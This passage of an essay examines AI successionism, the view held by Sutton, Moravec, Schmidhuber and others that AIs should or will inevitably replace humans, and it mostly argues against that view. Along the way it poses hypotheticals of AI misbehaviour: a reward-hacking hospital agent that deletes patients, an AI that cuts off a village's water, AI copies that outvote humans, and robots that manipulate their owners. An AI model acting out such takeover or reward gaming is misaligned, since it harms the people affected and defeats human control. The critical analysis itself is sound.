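David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is closer to Sutton in his research. Sutton was one of his mentors, and they co-wrote the paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup* that Silver had left to start Ineffable Intelligence. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver describes the company's mission as "making first contact with superintelligence" and hopes that its systems will discover new forms of science,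 technology, economics and even government. But he says this must be done for the benefit of humanity, and he has promised to give any money he makes from his shares to charities that save lives. An AI could also design a form of government without running it. Neither Silver nor Barto called for succession in these interviews.

Silver's plan for safety is to raise agents in simulations and watch how they treat others, including less intelligent ones. One of his investors thinks this may produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. But that would keep both human cruelty and human kindness out of the training, and the agents would learn whatever the simulation happened to reward. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is microscopic beside the real world and can't reproduce people's minds, among other things. If he is right, an agent that had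 been gentle with simulated people might still behave unexpectedly with real ones.

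## What does Sutton share with the earlier successionists, and did they influence him?

Sutton shares much of his case for succession with the earlier successionists. Schmidhuber also says that nobody can stop it, Page reportedly called digital life the next step in cosmic evolution, and Moravec thought of intelligent machines as our children. These similarities alone don't show influence, because Sutton could have reached the ideas independently or taken them from somebody else. We would need further evidence, such as a quotation or a credit.

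### A chart and a paradox

The clearest evidence that Sutton used Moravec's work is a graph in *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The graph showed how much computing power $1,000 would buy, and Sutton credited it to "Hans Moravec, 1998". He put it straight after his own forecast, which gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. Those dates were close to Moravec's forecast of robots that reason between 2030 and 2040.

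The graph also supported Sutton's view of how to do research. In the same talk, he said that researchers in chess, Go, language and object recognition had thought the key was human ideas, but it turned out to be large amounts of computing or data. Four years later he made this argument famous in *The Bitter Lesson*. The argument depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, which Moravec's graph shows.

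A price trend is not a reason to welcome machine rule, though. In his slides, Sutton also urges people to share power with AIs, but he credits nobody for that idea.

Sutton mentioned Moravec again in 2025. Patel had remarked that AIs can solve hard maths problems, which almost no animal can do, but can't keep learning throughout their lives, as all mammals do. Sutton replied, "Moravec's paradox," the usual name for Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for computers than perceiving and moving. Most AI researchers know the term, so his use of it is weak evidence of where he got his ideas on succession.

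A third possible link would be much more direct. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. The words about displacement may be Moravec's. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes a passage in which Moravec says he is "not as alarmed as many" because he considers the machines our "progeny". The words about displacement could fit that passage, since they describe the kind of prospect that alarms people. If Sutton was reading Moravec aloud, he drew on him for his welcome of machine successors as well as for the graph. If the words are Sutton's own, they are bleaker than anything he said to Patel.

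One of Sutton's ideas resembles Moravec's but may not have come directly from him. Sutton told Patel that an AI with spare computing power might send a copy of itself to study Indonesia, say, and then absorb what the copy had learned. He warned that this could be dangerous, because the new information might contain viruses or hidden goals that took over the original mind. Moravec had imagined people merging the memories of their copies, and superintelligences troubled by parasites. Sutton said he was responding to one of Patel's videos, which he had recently watched. The video may itself have owed something to Moravec, perhaps through people who didn't name him as their source.

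Sutton and Moravec may also have drawn separately on popular books about evolution. Sutton calls living things "replicators", a term from Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. The same book discusses the clay theory that gave Moravec the idea of a genetic takeover.

Among the others, Minsky credited Moravec with the attitude he preferred. Schmidhuber cited Sutton's textbook for its methods, not for any view about succession. Finney found de Garis's future "somewhat similar to Moravec", but didn't suggest that either had borrowed from the other. Guests at Musk's party remembered what Page said, but their accounts don't show what he had read.

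We can compare their arguments without knowing who read whom.

| | Nobody can stop it | It is the next stage of evolution | AIs are our offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| De Garis | No, people might fight to stop it | Yes | Only as a hope that artilects will respect their parents |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes | Partly; he compares teaching AIs to raising children |
| Page, as reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
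| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we choose to see them that way |

### If nobody can stop it

Sutton used to be less sure that AI was inevitable. In his 2015 slides he answered "No" to the question of whether it would inevitably happen if it was possible, because humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise, he thought, economic incentives would push towards superhuman AI, and people probably couldn't forbid it because there was "too much value, too many independent actors". He put the chance at about 90 per cent. By 2025 he was telling Patel that succession was inevitable, which is a stronger claim because succession requires AI to gain power as well as to exist.

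The decade in between gave him good reason to be more confident that AI would surpass people. Governments were slow to restrain AI during that time, but they had hardly tried, so this didn't show that they would fail if they did.

Even if succession were certain, that would not show it was good. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. They then treat this as support for the much bolder claim that whatever succession we get if we do nothing will be good.

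Believing in inevitability can also make it harder for people to work together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, used a mathematical model to explain why. One movement wants to limit AI to uses that help people instead of replacing them, and a rival movement opposes such limits. They fight a series of battles until one side has lost all its ground. Each movement may be split into several parts, such as artists, actors and writers, which fight separately. In the simplest version, the first movement's chance of winning any one battle is

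1 ÷ (1 + rival's relative strength × own parts ÷ rival's parts).

Suppose the rival is twice as strong and has two parts. If the first movement also has two parts, it wins a third of the battles, and its chance of winning the struggle is 20 per cent. If it unites, it wins half the battles, and its overall chance rises to 33 per cent.

Suppose that victory is worth $10,000 to each member and that uniting would cost each of them $1,000. Uniting adds about 13 percentage points to their chance of victory, which is worth about $1,300 to each member, so they should unite. Then someone convinces them that the rival is ten times as strong, not twice. They now think that uniting would raise their chance only from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, which is worth about $220, so they stay divided. Their real chance remains 20 per cent when it could have been 33 per cent.

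Politics is not really a series of battles with fixed odds, and Park and Tegmark describe their historical evidence as preliminary. But people are less willing to make sacrifices for a cause they think is lost, and that mechanism doesn't depend on the details.

Sutton could reply that false hope does harm too. If a flood is coming, villagers who believe they can build a dam in time may not move to higher ground. People who accept that AIs will gain power can prepare for it, and in 2015 Sutton called for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sharing power go well. This is a good reply if he is right about the odds, but at 90 per cent it makes sense for the villagers both to pack and to work on the dam.

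Sutton's preparations would also need cooperation. If too many independent actors are involved to agree on a ban, they may find it just as hard to agree on how to share power with AIs. Sutton might say that people keep agreements more willingly when they gain from them, but anyone who fears losing control of AI would gain from a ban.

Some AI developers use inevitability as a reason to go faster. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. A company that is sure its rivals will go ahead may achieve little by stopping. But if every company reasons this way, each company's progress helps convince the others that stopping is pointless.

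### The next stage of the universe

In the abstract of his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, Sutton suggested seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and concluded that people should embrace it. He doesn't explain why people should embrace a step because it is big and inevitable. According to standard cosmology, the stars will eventually burn out and leave the universe dark, and it would be strange to embrace that just because it is a big change that nobody can prevent.

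The 2015 slides contain an early version of Sutton's stages. He listed milestones in the development of life, from the Big Bang 14 billion years ago through the first replicators, humans, writing and the industrial revolution to computers. The events get closer together over time, as they do in Schmidhuber's list. Perhaps this is because people remember more of what happened recently, as Schmidhuber suggested. Sutton put three dots after superintelligence. If something else replaces AI, by this reasoning the AIs should welcome that too.

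Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that many of these thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness. Evolution gave us a strong appetite for sugar and fat, for example, which makes us prone to obesity now that food is plentiful. He also cited the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that everyone may be better off in the long run if all are generous, but evolution reliably produces individuals that exploit generosity. Competition could therefore be bad for the AIs as well as for us. If some machines spend half their resources on music and others spend everything on copying themselves, there may eventually be very little music.

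Hendrycks also quotes Sutton as saying that superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". Perhaps Sutton meant only that it will be enormously important. Taken literally, though, the phrase is at odds with his welcoming such AI, because something beyond good and bad can't be good.

Sutton has a fair answer to the sugar example: his next stage replaces blind evolution with design. In 2015 he pointed out that design can "overcome local minima", meaning that it can escape arrangements that no small change would improve. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. Evolution can't easily reverse this arrangement, because the intermediate eyes would probably see worse. An engineer could build the eye the other way round, and could also leave out the craving for sugar.

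But this shows only that designers are good at getting what they want, not what AI designers will want or whether it will be good for anyone else. It also leaves Maynard Smith's problem unsolved, because well-designed machines can still exploit one another if there are many of them and nobody enforces rules.

A better argument would start from what the earlier stages produced. Dust feels nothing, a fish perhaps feels a little, and people can love one another and understand the stars. If the next stage continues this trend, the universe will contain more of what we already value. This gives a reason to think that later is better, but only because later stages bring more love and understanding, so we would have to find out whether AIs would have them. The trend also gives little support for replacing people. Fish are still here, and a universe with both people and happy machines would continue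 the trend just as well as one with only machines.

### Are AIs our children?

Kulveit puts Moravec's remark about progeny next to one by Sutton: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." Sutton added that we guide and teach children but they grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. Moravec thought the machines might even be better to us than our children are. In the 1995 interview with Platt, which Elon University excerpts, he said that in the long term robots are much more likely to resurrect us.

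Parents do control their children, at least at first. They hold a toddler's hand near traffic and lock up the medicine, and they let go gradually as the child shows good judgement. If a grown son turns violent, the police can stop him because he is only about as strong as other men. If an AI became stronger than everyone else put together, its makers would need to know they could trust it before they let go. The comparison with children therefore supports careful supervision more than early freedom.

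Parents also share a nature with their children, and people disagree about how much AIs share ours. Language models offer the best evidence that they do, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up our jokes, manners and prejudices. But Sutton thinks these models are a dead end. He wants agents that learn from their own experience, and he told Patel that no basic process of animal learning involves imitation.

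Patel objected that people do learn from their elders. In the Arctic, nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial and error. Moravec expected machines to inherit the culture that people pass on this way, but an agent of Sutton's kind might learn only the things about people that it found useful.

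Sutton could say that kinship depends on how we treat AIs rather than on resemblance. In 2015 he spoke of an "enslavement problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He considered slavery morally wrong, and dangerous because superintelligent slaves would be "super-intelligent adversaries". He advised us to lose our sense of entitlement and include AIs in our circle of empathy.

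This is his most persuasive use of the idea, and it would be a good reason not to force conscious machines to do work they hate. But the danger he describes arises only if the machines want something else. Moravec imagined robots that enjoy serving people, and by Sutton's definition these would not be slaves. Many people would still object to creating a mind that is happy to obey, but for a different reason, and the robots would have no grievance to act on. We could also choose not to build superintelligent machines, and then there would be none to enslave.

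Even if AIs are our offspring, it doesn't follow that they should inherit everything. Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future. Parents who have a second child don't usually disinherit the first, so someone who thinks of AIs as family has reason to leave something to both humans and AIs.

### A worthy successor

Moravec's phrase "a worthy successor" has since come back into use. In the abstract of his 1994 talk, he wrote that once robots could reason like humans, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. He saw these as two descriptions of the same event and assumed that the successor would be worthy.

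Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and so valuable that we would want it to determine the future in our place. Someone who accepts this standard can still oppose building most AIs, because most might fail it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still allows digital species to replace humanity.

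Both words in the shared phrase are ordinary, so Faggella didn't necessarily get it from Moravec. Faggella has a clearer connection with Sutton, whom he interviewed in 2024 for his podcast series on worthy successors.

It is hard to decide what counts as a worthy successor. Faggella, quoted by Kulveit, describes the AI he has in mind as "above man as man is above rodents". People may well be worth more than rodents, but rodents have gained little from that and had no say in the judgment.

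In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. This is consistent with David Price's 2025 essay for The Wall Street Journal, which called the view niche but influential. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that the idea has gradually gained momentum. It also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI-based "Godhead", though it says some such movements may not have lasted long.

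Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the argument that it could end in disaster, which is uncomfortable for them because they want to think of themselves as good. Successionism removes this discomfort by making the builder a hero, on the right side of history and bringing about a good future. It may also console people who are sad about becoming obsolete. Kulveit expects the pressure to resolve the discomfort to be strongest among those closest to AI development, and to grow as more powerful AI gets nearer.

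This would help explain why an idea that is rare in the country can be common in one room in New York. It explains less about where the idea came from, since Moravec published *Mind Children* when he thought human-level machines were forty years away. Kulveit would say that new ideologies mostly reuse old material, and that Moravec supplied some of it. A bigger weakness is that builders could relieve the same discomfort by believing that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build such machines first. Kulveit accepts that successionism is a less common way to relieve it.

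Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false either. He thinks it is false and dangerous, but says he is mainly explaining its spread. Opponents of successionism can also take comfort in believing that people will always be in charge, so we still have to judge both views by their arguments.

Chatbots may now be helping to spread milder versions of the idea. Kulveit suggests that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious tend to multiply because they can win people's protection and attention. They often talk about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution. Companies counter this by training their chatbots to seem harmless and content to serve, and Kulveit doesn't claim to know which pressure is stronger.

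Kulveit proposes postponing the decision. He allows that a future humanity might choose to hand over to AI, but says people could first become much wiser, individually and together. Sutton would probably object that nobody can make the world wait, and Kulveit's proposal does depend on slowing AI down. But a successionist who wants a worthy successor, and not just any successor, also has reason to want the extra time.

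In November 2026, several leaders of AI companies, who are among the people best placed to bring about succession, publicly insisted that humans should stay in charge, according to Axios and Newsweek.

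## Where do they disagree, and does reinforcement learning explain it?

The five successionists welcome quite different futures. The last column of the table shows how well we know each man's opinion, not whether he is right.

| | Who is the successor? | Where do its values come from? | How far should humans control it? | What happens to humans? | How strong is the evidence that he thinks this? |
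|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots, and people who become machines | Human culture, plus laws that people build in | Closely on Earth, not at all in space | A long retirement, then perhaps life as simulations | Strong: his own books, papers and interviews |
| De Garis | Artilects | Nobody can predict them | People can only decide whether to build it | Billions die in a war, and artilects might kill the rest | Strong: his own writings, though he is torn |
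| Schmidhuber | Curious AIs that copy themselves across space | Curiosity, and whatever goals help AIs to multiply | He thinks nobody can control it for long | They live on without much influence | Strong: his own essays and interviews |
| Page | Digital minds, perhaps merged with people | Not reported | People should leave it free | They merge with machines; only Musk says he accepted extinction | Weak: other people's memories of private talks |
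| Sutton | AIs, or humans augmented with AI | A reward that somebody chooses, then experience | No central authority should control it | He allows for good and bad outcomes | Strong: his own talks and interviews |

At least one of Moravec's well-documented opinions turned out to be wrong. In 1995 he told Platt that unemployment in Europe was around 15 per cent and would essentially never come down, because productive machines were already starting to support everyone. Thirty years later the rate in the European Union was about 6 per cent.

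The choice of successor affects how much support the view seems to have. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want our biological species to be replaced by "posthumans" who are transformed versions of themselves. Sutton's forecast of "digital intelligence or augmented humans" covers both kinds of successor, so one listener might accept it while picturing her own uploaded mind in charge, and another while picturing machines with no connection to any living person.

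### Who chooses the values?

Suppose an AI runs a region's water supply and finds that it could save money by cutting off one remote village. Under Moravec's plan, the laws built into the machine would make it dislike the idea. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected companies with properly adjusted laws to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

An AI driven only by Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity would compare what it could learn from the village with and without water, and it might learn more from the drought. Sutton also wants some curiosity, and told Patel that an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better. But he doesn't offer that as a reason to expect kindness. Whether his AI spared the village would depend on the rest of its reward, and on whether it had learned that cooperating with villagers brings it more reward.

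When Sutton asked Patel whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on, he was questioning whether we have anything suitable to teach. His doubt is a problem for Moravec too. Human culture includes arguments both for and against slavery, so inheriting all of it would not settle which values a machine should have, and somebody would still have to choose them.

Moravec would have voters choose the machines' laws. Schmidhuber expects customers to do the selecting at first, and the AIs that multiply fastest to do it later. Sutton hasn't said who should choose the reward. Moravec's scheme therefore gives ordinary people the most say, but only while the machines obey the laws.

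Some newer successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors and, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, conclude that it is wrong to keep machines down. But it is unclear how we would know that a machine was morally superior. If we can already recognise better values, we can try to give them to machines from the start. Otherwise, a machine with better values may look the same to us as one that is merely powerful and confident.

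A successionist could reply that people sometimes recognise better values only after hearing the arguments, as many did with slavery. That is true, and a wise machine might persuade us of things we would never have thought of. But it would need to do so before it took over, while we could still say no.

### Tax them, free them or fight over them

Moravec wanted voters to tax robot companies and police them through laws built into them. Sutton opposes centralised control, so he would presumably dislike a mandatory legal code for every company on Earth. But Moravec meant his antitrust and police clauses to keep power spread out, which Sutton also wants.

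Page reportedly objected to restraining digital minds at all. Sutton's position is milder because he wants some AIs to be citizens, and citizens have to pay taxes and can be imprisoned for crimes such as bank robbery.

Citizenship for AIs would raise a new problem, though, because they can be copied. If a country with 30 million human voters made an AI a citizen, the AI could copy itself 31 million times before the election. If every copy could vote, they could outvote the humans. If all the copies shared one vote, somebody would have to decide when two of them had become different enough to deserve separate votes. Moravec avoided this problem by denying robots the vote, which is hard to defend if they are conscious and mind being ruled.

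De Garis wanted philosophers to create a field called "artilect ethics" to work out what rights artilects should have relative to people. He didn't think people could control an artilect once it existed, so any control had to apply to its builders.

De Garis's forecast of war is weak, but he took opponents more seriously than the others did. He assumed that the Terrans had good reasons and would act on them. Schmidhuber thinks humanity is too divided to stop AI, and Sutton has blamed fear of AI on people who benefit from it. Roughly half of de Garis's audiences voted against building artilects, so anyone who still plans to build them should expect resistance.

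### Choosing it or getting used to it

Moravec told Platt that people who don't love progress would "get used to it" and should even enjoy it because there would be so much wealth. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is a stricter standard, because people can get used to things they never agreed to.

Moravec relied on people's freedom not to buy each new kind of robot, but the later robots would influence that decision. He told Platt that one generation would claim to be conscious and have only its owner's interests at heart. The next would be more intelligent and, "because it loves you", would explain why you shouldn't do something you want to do.

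An owner deciding whether to upgrade again would therefore be taking advice from the product. If the advice is good, she may choose better than she would alone, as patients do with an honest doctor. But she would be trusting the robot to be honest while deciding how much to rely on robots.

Moravec at least described some ways people could refuse succession. They could stay on Earth and keep their pensions and votes, or take a payment and leave. Sutton has said very little about how to make succession voluntary.

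One way would be to ask everybody, as de Garis asked his audiences, but even a fair vote might not be enough. If 55 per cent of people voted to build artilects that might kill everyone, the other 45 per cent would face the same danger without having agreed to it. People accept losing votes about taxes partly because they can win the next election, but nobody could reverse extinction.

### From a way of learning to a view of the future

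Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and the field may have led him to successionism. Language models pick up many human preferences from human writing, but a reinforcement learner learns from its own experience, so humans may have less influence on its goals. Someone who expects the most powerful AIs to learn this way will expect them to be independent beings, and may come to see them as successors instead of tools.

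The argument is weakest where it moves from data to goals. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with almost no help from human players, but its programmers decided that it should try to win. Designers could also reward an agent for doing what people ask.

A reward for running a hospital is much harder to write than one for winning at chess. If managers rewarded an agent for shortening the waiting list, it might learn to send reminders to old addresses and then delete the patients who didn't reply. The managers chose the reward, but the agent would have learned to do something they never wanted. Reinforcement learning therefore gives some reason to expect machines whose aims differ from ours.

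That is at least as good a reason to fear succession as to welcome it. Barto, who knows the same theory as Sutton, concludes that designers should specify rewards carefully.

Reinforcement learning might also encourage successionism by making humans seem less special, since its theory treats anything that senses, acts and receives rewards as an agent. Sutton told Patel that his "canonical example" is that an AI agent is like a person. When Patel brought up research on what distinguishes humans from other animals, Sutton asked why he was trying to distinguish them. Someone who has spent decades describing people, squirrels and programs in the same terms might not mind much which of them inherits the world. This is a plausible explanation for holding the view but a weak argument for it, since physics also describes people and rocks in the same terms.

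Sutton's published case for succession doesn't rely on reinforcement learning. He doesn't mention it in any of the four steps. In the abstract of his 2026 talk in Los Angeles, he lists learning from experience, decentralised cooperation and embracing AI as three points, without deriving any of them from the others.

### Do the other cases fit?

Moravec reached a similar view from robotics, though his ideas overlapped with reinforcement learning, because his robots would learn from internal signals of reward and punishment. He wrote that this conditioning might in time "censor an entire application program" if the results kept being bad, so a robot could end up refusing a job its owner had bought it to do. But he welcomed robots because he expected them to get their goals from us. The proposed link between reinforcement learning and welcoming successors relies on the opposite idea, that AIs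 seem like successors because so little in them comes from us.

De Garis's evolved networks also improved by trial and error rather than by copying people, so reinforcement learning isn't the only method that might produce independent machines. Page ran a search company, and his argument, as reported, doesn't depend on how the machines learn.

Schmidhuber is a better example of the link. His curious agents are reinforcement learners, and he welcomes a future in which their descendants fill the galaxy. But as a boy he already wanted to build a scientist cleverer than himself, and that ambition may have drawn him to reinforcement learning.

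Other leading figures in the field have not followed Sutton. Barto urges caution, and Silver says that superintelligence must benefit humanity. John Schulman, who led the work on proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Schulman commented that the statement would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable starts from the lack of such coordination, and neither man can determine whether governments can cooperate from knowing how agents learn.

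### What a handful of famous people can show

Page's case suggests that people can become successionists without working in reinforcement learning, and Barto's suggests that decades in the field don't always lead to that view. The field could still make the view more common. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 reinforcement learning researchers are successionists, but only 5 per cent of 9,000 other AI researchers. The view is then twice as common inside the field, yet 450 of the 550 successionists work outside it. So even if most famous successionists work outside the field, that is no evidence against the link.

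Barto, Silver and Schulman don't tell us much either. If 5 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers were successionists, the chance that three chosen at random would include none is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

If 30 per cent were, the chance would still be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

Barto, Silver and Schulman weren't chosen at random. Barto and Silver come to mind because they worked with Sutton, and Schulman because he signed a public statement. They may also have opinions about succession that they have never mentioned.

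Temperament may matter more than field. Sutton told Patel that he is content to be out of step with his colleagues for decades, because he has occasionally turned out to be right. Moravec built his first robot from scrap metal at 10, and told Platt that he had been "obsessively committed to robots" long before he finished his doctorate. People like this may be more willing to spend a career on an unfashionable idea and to defend an unpopular opinion in public. But a shy successionist would never have become famous for the view, so temperament may explain only why these men became known for it.

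### What researchers have told surveys

A survey of ordinary researchers would be better evidence, but the main surveys ask what AI will do to people, not whether it should replace them.

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some people gave much higher numbers.

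If most researchers had agreed with Sutton that power will inevitably pass to AI, the median answer would probably have been far higher, unless they thought that losing power needn't be severe. The answers don't measure approval, since someone who said 90 per cent might be horrified or delighted. The researchers may also have changed their minds since 2023, because AI has improved so much.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* gives a 2022 question with a similar limitation. The question asks machine learning researchers to assume that human-level AI will exist and to say how positive or negative its long-run impact will be "on humanity". A successionist who expected wonderful machines to replace us and someone who dreaded the same outcome could both honestly answer that the impact on humanity would be extremely bad.

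Some people in the industry expect succession without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying. He would agree with much of Sutton's forecast, but he sounded resigned to it, while Sutton sounds proud.

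Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A successionist could also favour a slowdown, to get a better successor. But if Musk is right that Page wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, most of these researchers disagree with Page.

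They might sympathize more with his complaint about speciesism. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about two-thirds of the 254 AI researchers who answered one question thought AI systems capable of suffering could exist one day. Anyone who believes this has reason to care how people would treat such machines, though not necessarily to want them in charge.

Who is surveyed matters as much as what they are asked. Before a Harvard event about the risk of human extinction from AI, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure.

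To test the link with reinforcement learning, someone would have to ask researchers inside and outside the field whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity, and the question would have to specify what would happen to the people. If 10 per cent of researchers inside the field and 5 per cent of those outside it would say yes, the survey would need about 430 people in each group to have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.
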